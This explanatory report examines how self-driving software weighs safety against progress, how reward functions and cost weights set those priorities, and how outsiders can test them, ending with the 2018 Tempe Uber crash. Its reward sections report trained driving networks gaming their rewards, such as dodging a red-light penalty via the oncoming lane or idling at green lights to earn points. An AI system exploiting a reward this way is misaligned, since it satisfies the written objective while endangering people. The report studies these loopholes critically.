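# Hidden priorities in self-driving software and how to verify them

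## How self-driving software reaches a decision, and why outsiders cannot see it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. It uses data from cameras and other sensors to control steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, and had passed 200 million driverless miles by the time it published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a human to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD is therefore officially classified as a driver assistance feature. That classification is based on who is responsible for watching the road, so a supervised system can still be technically advanced, as Tesla argues in its *Article 39* dashboard,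 a collection of evidence for European regulators.

Anyone who drives has to balance safety, progress, comfort and legality. A driver who hangs back behind a wobbling cyclist gives up half a minute to lower the chance of hitting someone. Driving software makes these trade-offs continually, and its code or trained networks determine how much priority each goal gets. The companies publish a fair amount about the general design of those networks but very little about the priorities.

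### From sensor data to steering

Engineers traditionally build the software as a chain of stages, each passing its results to the next. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) lists the main stages as localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. An invented but ordinary scene shows what each does. A car is travelling at 40 km/h along a two-lane street. A delivery van is stopped half in the lane forty metres ahead, and a cyclist ten metres short of the van is riding towards it.

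Localisation works out where the car is on a digital map of lanes, signs and crossings. Perception begins with detection, in which the software registers that something solid occupies two patches of the road ahead. Classification then labels each object, here "vehicle" for the van and "bicycle" for the rider. Other labels might be "pedestrian" or "unknown". The label affects later steps because the software may predict that a bicycle will move differently from a person on foot. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next. The software stores each object's past positions as its tracking history and uses simple arithmetic to calculate speed and direction from them. For example, a rider who was 2.5 metres further back half a second ago is moving at 5 metres a second, while the van, whose position has not changed, is stationary.

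Path prediction estimates where everyone will go next. At 5 metres a second, the rider will reach the van in two seconds and have to go round it, so the bicycle's most likely path swings out into the space the car was about to use. The planner, which chooses the car's own path and speed, then compares options. The car could slow down and follow the bicycle, cross the centre line to pass both the bicycle and the van, or stay in the lane and squeeze by. In many designs, a cost function scores each option by adding penalties for passing close to a person, losing time, braking hard or crossing a line, and the planner picks the one with the lowest total. The control software turns the chosen path into movements of the steering, brakes and motor. Then the cycle runs again on fresh sensor data.

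A bystander sees the car slow down and pull in behind the bicycle. Perhaps the cost function heavily penalises passing near cyclists. But the same behaviour would result from a heavy penalty on crossing the centre line, a wrong prediction that the rider was about to fall, or a classification error that mistook the parked van for a car waiting in a queue, none of which has to do with how much the system protects cyclists.

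An engineer who can inspect the stages one by one can diagnose a mistake much more easily. In *AI Transparency*, Drew Bagnell (2024) of Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, gives the example of a truck that fails to move off at a green light. The engineer can check whether the software missed the traffic light, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or got all of that right and still chose badly. Each of these faults needs a separate repair.

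### One network in place of the chain

The chain has weaknesses that have pushed most of the industry away from its pure form. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, points out that handwritten rules and interfaces cope badly with rare situations, and that an early error in perception grows as later stages build on it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, argued in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, that driving is full of small value judgements and that programmers cannot write them all down. His example was a car facing a giant puddle with an empty oncoming lane beside it. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, while a sensible driver would go round.

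The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that developers train to turn sensor data into a driving path or direct control commands, without separately programmed stages. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In imitation learning, training adjusts the weights until the output resembles what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the network drives by trial and error, usually in simulation, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Elluswamy said the network has to reduce roughly two billion units of input, from several cameras and some 30 seconds of history, to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration. Such a network has no separate code for handling a particular situation, such as a puddle.

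A vision-language-action model also uses text. It combines a vision-language model, which is a network that handles both images and words, with a component that produces driving actions. Hu and colleagues write this as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the inputs (camera images, the vehicle's own motion, perhaps an instruction in words), *F* is the vision-language model and *H* is the component that converts its output into an action *a*. That component may produce a path directly, or it may generate several candidates and pick one with a learned cost function. Some designs run everything through a single model. In others, a slow vision-language model gives general guidance while a faster planner works out the path.

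Bagnell notes that some writers use "end-to-end" more loosely, for any system in which the training signal can pass through every part, even when the parts keep distinct jobs. Software can therefore be trained end-to-end and still contain stages that an engineer can inspect.

### What Waymo, Tesla and NVIDIA use now

Waymo's cars are of that mixed kind. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and quickly produces a list of objects, along with richer numerical descriptions that it has learned to generate. A second component, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can signal that the car should turn round, even though the lane may be physically clear. A decoder combines the output of both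 components, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Training signals flow through all three parts. The networks in the car are compact versions that Waymo trains to reproduce the behaviour of much larger ones. A separate validation layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo says it rejected a pure end-to-end design because it is hard to understand how one reaches its decisions.

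Tesla has gone furthest towards the single network. Elluswamy describes one large model that takes in camera video, maps, navigation, audio and the car's own motion and returns the next action. The model can also produce outputs such as detected vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, which engineers use for debugging. Version 15, which Tesla began to release on 21 November 2026, keeps this design. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) reports that the driving model has about 3 billion weights.

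The chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, runs two systems side by side. One is an end-to-end system that includes its vision-language-action model, Alpamayo, and the other is a safety-certified classical system for perception and planning. NVIDIA describes the same pairing in connection with the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with the end-to-end system doing the core driving and the classical system providing guardrails.

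These differences may be smaller in practice than in the marketing. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a December 2025 comparison from Understanding AI, points out that even Wayve, a British company that promotes a single network for everything, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

A second system that can overrule the main one also makes the car's behaviour harder to interpret. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, an engineer at the robotaxi developer Motional, describes a test in which a car correctly detected a cyclist and stopped. Anyone watching would have credited the experimental planner, but it had not based its decisions on the cyclist at all, and a safety backup had applied the brakes. The stop was good evidence about how that car behaved with its backup working, but no evidence that the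 planner gave way to cyclists.

### Three meanings of "optimising for"

Someone who asks what a driving system is optimising for may have any of three things in mind.

The training target is the standard developers use to adjust the network's weights. Tesla told European regulators that its target is to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. Waymo uses reinforcement learning, which applies rewards and penalties, in simulation. It supports this training with an automated evaluator called the Critic, which checks for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Developers apply the training target before the car is on the road, and the vehicle does not need to carry a copy of it.

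While driving, the software may use a cost function, a formula that ranks candidate paths. Developers may have written it by hand, or a network may have learned it, in which case nobody chose its terms directly. A network that outputs steering commands may have no separate formula of this kind. Tesla attributes FSD's path to "a continuous probabilistic optimization", a phrase that does not identify the quantity being optimised.

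A system's effective priorities are the trade-offs that the finished car makes in traffic, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The specified objective is what the developers did write down, as a training target, a reward or a cost function. Outsiders usually want to know the effective priorities, but a company's documents usually describe the specified objective.

Speeding shows how a system's instructions and its learned behaviour can differ. Good human drivers often keep up with traffic that is over the limit, so a network trained to imitate them can learn to do the same, even though the instruction to imitate them doesn't mention speeding. Tesla asked the European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the traffic around it. To support the request, it examined 708 randomly selected moments in Europe when FSD was over the detected limit, and found that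 in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was going no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. At those moments, keeping pace with traffic took priority over the posted limit. The sample contains only moments of speeding, so it doesn't show how often FSD speeds. It also doesn't show whether the behaviour was copied from human drivers or came from a maximum speed that Tesla's engineers set on purpose, since either could produce the same figures.

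### Secrecy and unreadability

An outsider who wants to get past behaviour and look at the mechanism meets two obstacles, and different remedies apply to them.

Secrecy is the simpler reason. The company has the source code, network weights, driving logs and numerical thresholds, and does not release them. Understanding AI's reporter interviewed Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, and still had to guess from an older research paper how the cars represent the objects around them. The same reporter found no details of how Wayve's safety subsystem works. Tesla claimed that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company has not defined the events it counts or the baseline. Fernández Llorca and colleagues write that the data relevant to crash investigators may be proprietary and spread over several devices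 in the vehicle, and that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain it and special software to interpret it.

Even if the company handed over everything, outsiders still could not read the software's priorities. An engineer can find a handwritten rule in the code. In a trained network, the tendency to yield to a cyclist is spread over millions or billions of weights, none of which stands for cyclists or for yielding, so even the people who trained the network cannot look the priority up. Tomov gives an example from Motional, where a test car kept stopping near a traffic cone. Its operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers took the cone away. They found the cause only with an extra tool they had built to make the planner act through concepts that people can read. The planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

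Secrecy and unreadability can occur separately. A braking threshold written in ordinary code is readable but may be secret. NVIDIA publishes open versions of Alpamayo, so anyone can download the weights, but nobody can tell from reading them what following distance the model will keep. Customers' cars don't run these open versions. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* explains that NVIDIA offers them as large "teachers", from which developers derive smaller production models. A regulator or a court can end secrecy with an order, but unreadability can be overcome only partly, and only with experiments and research tools.

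Designs with inspectable stages reduce the problem but do not remove it. A list of detected objects shows whether the software detected a cyclist, which is very useful after a crash, but it does not show how much room the planner would give one. Bagnell acknowledges this limit in Aurora's own design. He notes that a person can report having thought the light was red without being able to explain why, and he does not expect unlimited insight from a statistical model.

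The picture on the dashboard is an even weaker guide. FSD used to draw the vehicles and lanes it had detected as computer graphics. Version 15 replaces the drawing with a realistic generated video, which Tesla has presented as the output of the same network that drives the car. According to Teslarati's more detailed account, a separate model of about 1 billion weights produces the video and shares with the driving model only the component that first processes the camera images. A cyclist who appears on the screen has left some trace in that shared component, but the video doesn't show whether the driving model used it.

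### What a software update does to a finding

Both companies keep changing the software. Waymo repeats a cycle in which the Critic flags poor driving, engineers retrain the networks and test them in simulation, and a new release goes out to the fleet. Tesla described version 15 as an upgrade to every part of the driving network. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the release notes, which list better detection of road signs, small animals and debris, and changed speed handling in school zones. Any test of how version 14 responded to a dog in the road therefore examined software that updated cars no longer run. Older Teslas with less powerful computers still run a reduced version 14.

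Even two cars on the same release can behave differently. FSD now slows down for speed cameras, but if the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows there. Tesla also lets drivers choose among profiles that affect speed. A tester therefore has to record the software version, the car's computer, the settings and any stored preferences along with the result.

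However, an update may not change the behaviour it was meant to change. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven on past stopped school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes Waymo attributing the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses. Waymo reported the repair complete that November. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

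## Where a vehicle's priorities are set

The US regulator's question about Waymo's school-bus repair is narrow enough to answer because it concerns one behaviour, stopping for a school bus, and investigators can compare incidents before and after one software change. Most people would rather know whether Waymo puts children ahead of keeping traffic moving. No test result could settle that question, because it doesn't specify a situation, an amount or a software version.

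A checkable claim about a vehicle's priorities has to specify the software release, the driving conditions and a result that would prove it wrong. One example is "On this release, at 40 km/h with the oncoming lane empty, the car never passes a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of clearance." A tester could refute that in an afternoon if it were false, whereas "The car protects cyclists" is too vague to test. The person drafting the claim also has to decide where in the system the priority might be set, because a number in a settings file, a missing label and behaviour copied from human drivers each leave different evidence.

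### Priorities written into the driving software

In a planner with a cost function, the weights determine how much of one thing the planner will trade for another. Suppose a planner adds 30 points to a plan's cost for passing within a metre of a cyclist and 4 points for each second of delay. It will wait behind the cyclist if it expects a delay of less than 7.5 seconds and squeeze past if it expects a longer one. Doubling both numbers wouldn't change its choice, so readers can learn very little from a company's statement that safety has "the highest weight" unless the company also gives the other weights and their units. Some open-source driving software has its weights in files that anyone can read.

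A hard limit rules out a path however well it scores on everything else. Waymo's validation layer, which can block a proposed path, works this way. Someone who reads the weights without the limits can be badly misled. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings for a simulated "careful driver", including a speeding penalty of zero. The simulator separately caps the careful driver's speed at the top speed of the human driver in the original recording, plus a tolerance, rather than at the posted limit.

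An alarm threshold sets how confident the software must be that there is a danger, or how long it must wait, before it acts. In 2018, for example, Uber's test cars delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The list of object classes sets priorities less visibly. If the software has no label for wheelchair users, developers cannot have given them their own predicted speed or safety margin. Collenalties can also differ by class. NAVSIM, a common research benchmark, scores planned paths against recorded traffic. Its collision term is 0, 0.5 or 1, with a smaller penalty for hitting a static object than for hitting a road user (*DriveWLA*, 2026). Some planners receive no classes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a simulated driver trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. It received only each object's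 position, size and speed, because the perception software on the researchers' real car does not tell pedestrians from vehicles. The network might infer from size and speed that an object is a person, but it has no "pedestrian" setting that anyone could inspect.

Traffic-rule settings determine which laws the car treats as binding and how far it may bend the others. In 2022, Tesla recalled a feature with such a setting, which let cars roll slowly through stop signs. The choice can also be hidden in a data format. Sisask and colleagues used a map that stored stop lines and yield lines as one type. Because yield signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers treated every line as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing one. The car learned to stop for traffic but not for signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched in a simulator, there was no other vehicle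 the car needed to respond to.

Selectable driving styles, such as Tesla's speed profiles, mean that one software release can have several sets of priorities. Rowe and colleagues went further and made the reward weights an input to the network. During training, each simulated car received random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and other terms, and the network learned to drive accordingly. After training, the same network drives cautiously or aggressively depending on a dozen numbers supplied at the start. An auditor who had all of the network's internal weights but not those numbers would not know how cautiously the car would drive.

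### Priorities that come from training

Training data carry priorities that nobody wrote down. These can include speeding with the traffic and driving past people waiting at a crossing. Engineers shape these priorities when they choose which clips to keep, for example by removing those that show speeding. Scoring rules can also build in human habits. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes how the extended NAVSIM score waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the same scene broke it too.

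Training rewards are more explicit, but the network's response to them is hard to foresee. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an early baseline whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, so the best strategy was often to stay parked. Sisask and colleagues penalised their car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and the car learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. That manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. The penalty was substantial, and someone who read only the written reward would have concluded that the car respected red lights.

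| Where the priority sits | A claim someone could check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weights | The planner accepts ten seconds of delay to avoid passing a cyclist within a metre | The weights and their units, or repeated track tests |
| Hard limits | No setting allows the car to exceed the posted limit by more than 10% | The limit in the code, plus logs of speed against posted limits |
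| Alarm thresholds | The car brakes hard once its estimate that a person is ahead passes 0.5% | The threshold and the logged estimates |
| Object classes | The software has a label for wheelchair users and predicts their paths separately | The class list and the prediction code |
| Traffic-rule settings | The car makes a full stop at every stop sign, even on an empty road | Roadside video or a track test |
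| Driving styles | The fastest style leaves pedestrians as much room as the slowest | The same test in every style |
| Training data | Drivers yield in at least 95% of the training clips that show someone waiting at a crossing | A random sample of the clips |
| Training rewards | No gain in progress or comfort can make up for hitting a person | The full reward formula and the rules for ending a training run |

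A tester on a public road could check the stop-sign claim without the company's help. Checking the claims about classes, data and rewards requires documents or access from the company. Those claims are also about the specified objective, so confirming one doesn't show that the finished car behaves accordingly.

### The braking threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that a person is in the car's path. Let *H* be the cost of hitting that person, in whatever units the planner uses. Let *F* be the cost of braking hard for nothing, which includes a jolt for the passengers, lost time and some risk that the driver behind runs into the car. If the car carries on, the expected cost is *pH*. If it brakes, and braking reliably prevents the collision, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Braking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

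*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If the designers count hitting a person as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If they count it as 20 times worse, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At the threshold, the odds against a person being there equal *H*/*F*, so designers who choose 1,000 are willing to have the car brake needlessly 1,000 times to avoid hitting one person.

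An engineer can make this change without thinking about pedestrians. If passengers complain about jerky braking and the engineer raises *F* fiftyfold, the threshold moves from 0.1% to 4.8% even though *H* stays the same. A setting changed for comfort therefore also affects safety. In practice the car is more likely to brake late than not at all, because the estimate usually rises as the car gets closer. If the estimate takes half a second to rise from 0.1% to 4.8%, a car at 50 km/h travels another seven metres before it brakes.

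Researchers have often treated braking as a matter of comfort. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the penalty for braking as a comfort term and cites five works that use one. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found two publications that penalise hard braking and warned that the penalty can conflict with safety.

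The formula doesn't account for the fact that braking often only reduces the harm. If braking removes a fraction *e* of the expected harm, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *eH*), so halving the benefit of braking roughly doubles the threshold when *H* is large. A very low threshold isn't necessarily safer, because needless hard stops cause rear-end crashes, which a careful designer would count in *F*.

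An outsider can't infer a low *H*/*F* from late braking alone, because the cameras may have detected the person late and kept *p* small. An end-to-end model may contain no separate *p*, *H* or *F*, but it still starts to brake at some level of evidence. Testers can measure that level, for example by recording how far from a half-hidden dummy the car first slows down. The result depends on both the car's perception and its priorities.

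### How much crash risk a reward accepts

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) raises similar questions about the rewards used in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. It proposes eight sanity checks, which work equally well on a planner's cost function. Four of them identify definite faults: unsafe reward shaping, rankings that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a network can learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing goals, goals counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

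Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only good outcomes. It speeds up learning but can also discourage good driving. For example, one of the publications used a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Of the eight of those they examined closely, none separated the shaping from the real objective or guaranteed that it was harmless.

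They then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car, but of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to calculate scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

The other two could still be far too tolerant of risk, and an indifference point measures by how much. It uses three outcomes: a completed trip, a parked car and a crash. Let *G* be the total reward for each. The indifference point is the probability *p* of completing the trip at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

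*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(completed) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, parking earns 0 and a crash loses 90. Then *p* is 0.9, so driving scores higher than parking on average as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues converted *p* into kilometres per crash to compare the rewards with human drivers. They used police-reported crash rates for US drivers and, as a low benchmark, estimated the rate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

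Such small penalties have a practical purpose. Early in training, a network crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it learns to stay put, as the baseline in *DriveMind* did. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but reply that developers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or start with a network that already drives reasonably well. The reward that defines the task would then still describe what people want.

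All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues about their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Each team's reward values therefore reflect what worked in one simulator with one learning method, and are poor evidence of how heavily anyone thought a crash should be penalized.

These were research prototypes, and the study doesn't show what any company's reward looked like. A tolerant reward does not necessarily produce a reckless car. A crash usually brings no reward, so a network that can avoid one without giving up progress will learn to do so. The tolerance matters when taking a risk would let the car make more progress, such as by entering a gap in traffic that is only just big enough.

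### Driving rewards since 2021

Many newer rewards multiply where older ones added. The original NAVSIM score, which *DriveWLA* sets out, is

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*) / 12

*NC* is the collision term, and *DAC* records whether the car stayed on the drivable area. *EP* is progress, *C* is comfort, and *TTC* is whether the car kept a safe time-to-collision, the time left before it would hit something if nobody changed course. If the car hits another road user through its own fault, *NC* becomes zero and so does the whole score, however comfortable the ride. The extended version adds gates for driving direction and red lights. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers now often use these benchmark scores directly as training rewards, so the benchmark's trade-offs become the car's specified objective.

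Inside the bracket, a path with full progress but a dangerously short time-to-collision scores 7/12, the same as a path on which the car stands still safely and comfortably.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) removed most of the added terms. Their car earns up to 100 points for completing its route. Speeding, discomfort and near misses reduce the points it earns at that moment, and a collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and deducts one further point. They had found that a car trained with a popular older reward, which gave it points for matching a target speed, learned to wait at green lights. The target speed at a red light is zero, so the car could easily earn points by staying still, and it stayed through the short green phase until the next red. The simpler reward removed that incentive. The researchers kept a shaping penalty for straying from the centre of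 the lane, because the car ignored lanes without it.

Knox and colleagues' test also works on these newer rewards. The table assumes a crash at 10 metres a second where speed affects the penalty, uses the settings the researchers chose for the finished driver, and leaves out very small terms. The figures in the last column follow from the researchers' formulas but were not reported by them.

| Reward | Staying parked | Crashing halfway | Completing the trip | Crash risk at which driving and parking score the same |
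|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score, one short scene | 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| Rowe and colleagues, "careful driver" | 0 | −4 | 1 | 20% |
| Sisask and colleagues, eight waypoints | 0 | −1 | 2 | 67% |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA simulator | 0 | 49 | 100 | None: even a certain crash scores higher |

Three of the four now score a parked car above a crash, which most of the 2021 rewards did not. The tolerated risk is still enormous for trips that last seconds or minutes. The NAVSIM result is the most surprising because its collision gate looks absolute, but the gate is absolute only when the outcome is certain. When the outcome is uncertain, a collision lowers the score from 1 to 0, while standing still scores 0.58, so driving has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a collision is below 42%.

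Jaeger and colleagues' reward discourages crashes in another way, by ending the drive. A car that crashes loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route, so the penalty shrinks as the car nears the end. This caused a problem in a second simulator with 15-second scenes, where the cars drove aggressively for short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions until the researchers added a bonus for surviving to the end of the scene.

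Other researchers have tried to avoid exchange rates by ranking the goals. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that under a strict ranking, a car that always puts clearance before progress may stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. They therefore let a lower goal decide whenever two actions are nearly equal on the higher one. In simulation, their cars had fewer collisions and completed more trips than cars driven by comparable networks. But the designer has to choose how near counts as equal, and that number again trades safety against progress. *ScenicRules* (2026) ranks groups of rules in an explicit order that can change with the driving context. The explicit order is an improvement for auditors because anyone can read and dispute it.

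Developers can also build rewards from human judgement. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a benchmark in which people rated possible paths. The benchmark compares the car's path with the rated ones only at three and five seconds ahead, so a network could stray from them at other times and still score well. It also gives credit for the best match among up to three rated paths, so a network could aim for whichever was easiest to copy. The researchers changed the training reward to check the path every second and blend the ratings.

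When the weights are an input, as in Rowe and colleagues' system, developers do not have to choose one set before training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that the design effort then goes into choosing the range of weights to sample during training. A network that never trained with a high collision penalty has not practiced driving with such a strong incentive to avoid collisions.

Yang and colleagues' survey suggests that the habits Knox and colleagues criticised have persisted after the move away from the old formulas. Developers usually tune the weights by hand and do not always report the gating rules, and a combined score can rise even when safety or comfort gets worse. The survey recommends reporting each component separately. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) gives an example of separating the effects of different rewards.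 A planner trained on safety rewards alone reached 72.0 on the extended NAVSIM score, adding progress raised it to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Some of that gain was to be expected because the extended score itself counts progress and comfort.

### Stated priorities and crash dilemmas

Companies and governments have sometimes stated a priority outright, usually about whom a car should save when it cannot save everyone. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz safety manager, told *Car and Driver* that the company's future self-driving cars would protect the people inside. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reported that this held even at the cost of pedestrians' lives. Von Hugo reasoned that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should save "the one in the car". Mercedes soon reversed its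 position and said that such a choice would be unethical and illegal, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Neither statement described software in a car on sale, so the reversal is not evidence that any code changed.

Germany addressed vehicles' priorities through public rules. In June 2017 the transport minister's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, a report with 20 guidelines. According to a summary by the Australian transport research centre iMOVE, the guidelines put protecting human life before avoiding damage to property and forbid software from choosing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules that August, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government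 to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

An auditor can check parts of these rules. One check is whether the planner always penalizes hitting a person more than hitting a parked van, and another is whether the class list has separate labels for children and adults. A separate label for children would not by itself break the rule, since a planner might use it to predict that a child will run into the road. The auditor would have to find out whether the label also changes the penalty for a collision.

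People who think crash dilemmas matter emphasize the question of who decides. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, asked in response to von Hugo whether company executives should settle such cases and, in effect, put a value on each life. Bystanders never agreed to the car's terms and do not get the protection its buyers paid for. Pointing out that these crashes are rare is a weak reply, because a manufacturer copies the same choice into every car it sells.

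Everyday risk matters partly because a car seldom faces a clean choice between two deaths. It would have to know that a fatal crash was unavoidable and who would die on each path, whereas real software works with uncertain estimates. Slashdot's *When Mercedes-Benz Starts Selling Self-Driving Cars, It Will Prioritize Driver's Safety* (2016) quotes von Hugo as saying in the same interview that 99 percent of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations. Small risks also add up, even when no single decision looks like a dilemma. If a fleet passes 50 million cyclists a year, and driving slightly closer raises the chance of contact from one in ten million to two in ten million, the fleet hits five more cyclists every year.

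Everyday trade-offs are better evidence of what a system is optimising for, because they happen often enough to measure. They also raise a milder form of the Mercedes question. When a pedestrian steps out and a lorry is close behind, braking hard lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises it for the people in the car. A tester can stage this on a track with a dummy pedestrian, with and without a vehicle following closely, and measure whether the car brakes later or less hard when braking puts its own occupants at risk.

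## The 2018 Tempe crash and the misclassified pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own automated driving system. According to Business Insider, Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed in a crash with an autonomous vehicle.

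The investigation produced the fullest public record of how a closed system classified a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the changes in the software's label for Herzberg and in the path it predicted for her.

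### The last six seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the posted limit. It was dark, but street lamps lit the road. The automated system had been driving for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Herzberg walked from the central median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres further along the road.

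Uber's software combined data from radar, lidar and cameras, and could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. In the table, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the rest are the author's estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
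| 5.2 | 100 m | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
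| 1.5 | 28 m | 43.8 mph | Other (unknown) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 4 m | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. It predicted no conflict with her until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane.

At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software planned for a right turn at the next junction, and the car slowed by about 4 mph for that turn before the last moment. A witness might have taken this for a late reaction to Herzberg, and a video of the car alone would not have shown the real reason.

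### Why the software never predicted a crossing

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a "goal", the place objects with that label usually head for. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and treated it as new. One position isn't enough to calculate speed, so the software usually predicted that a newly labelled object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", assumed that the object was stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The software labelled Herzberg "other" 5.2 seconds before impact, a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, and each time it discarded her earlier positions.

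Even a crude use of that record, dividing the distance between two positions by the time between them, would have predicted the conflict while the car was still 74 metres away. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. According to the NTSB, she had just entered the left-hand through lane 1.7 seconds later. By this report's own estimate from the lane widths, that was about 3 metres further on, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres a second. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at that pace she would step into the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her there.

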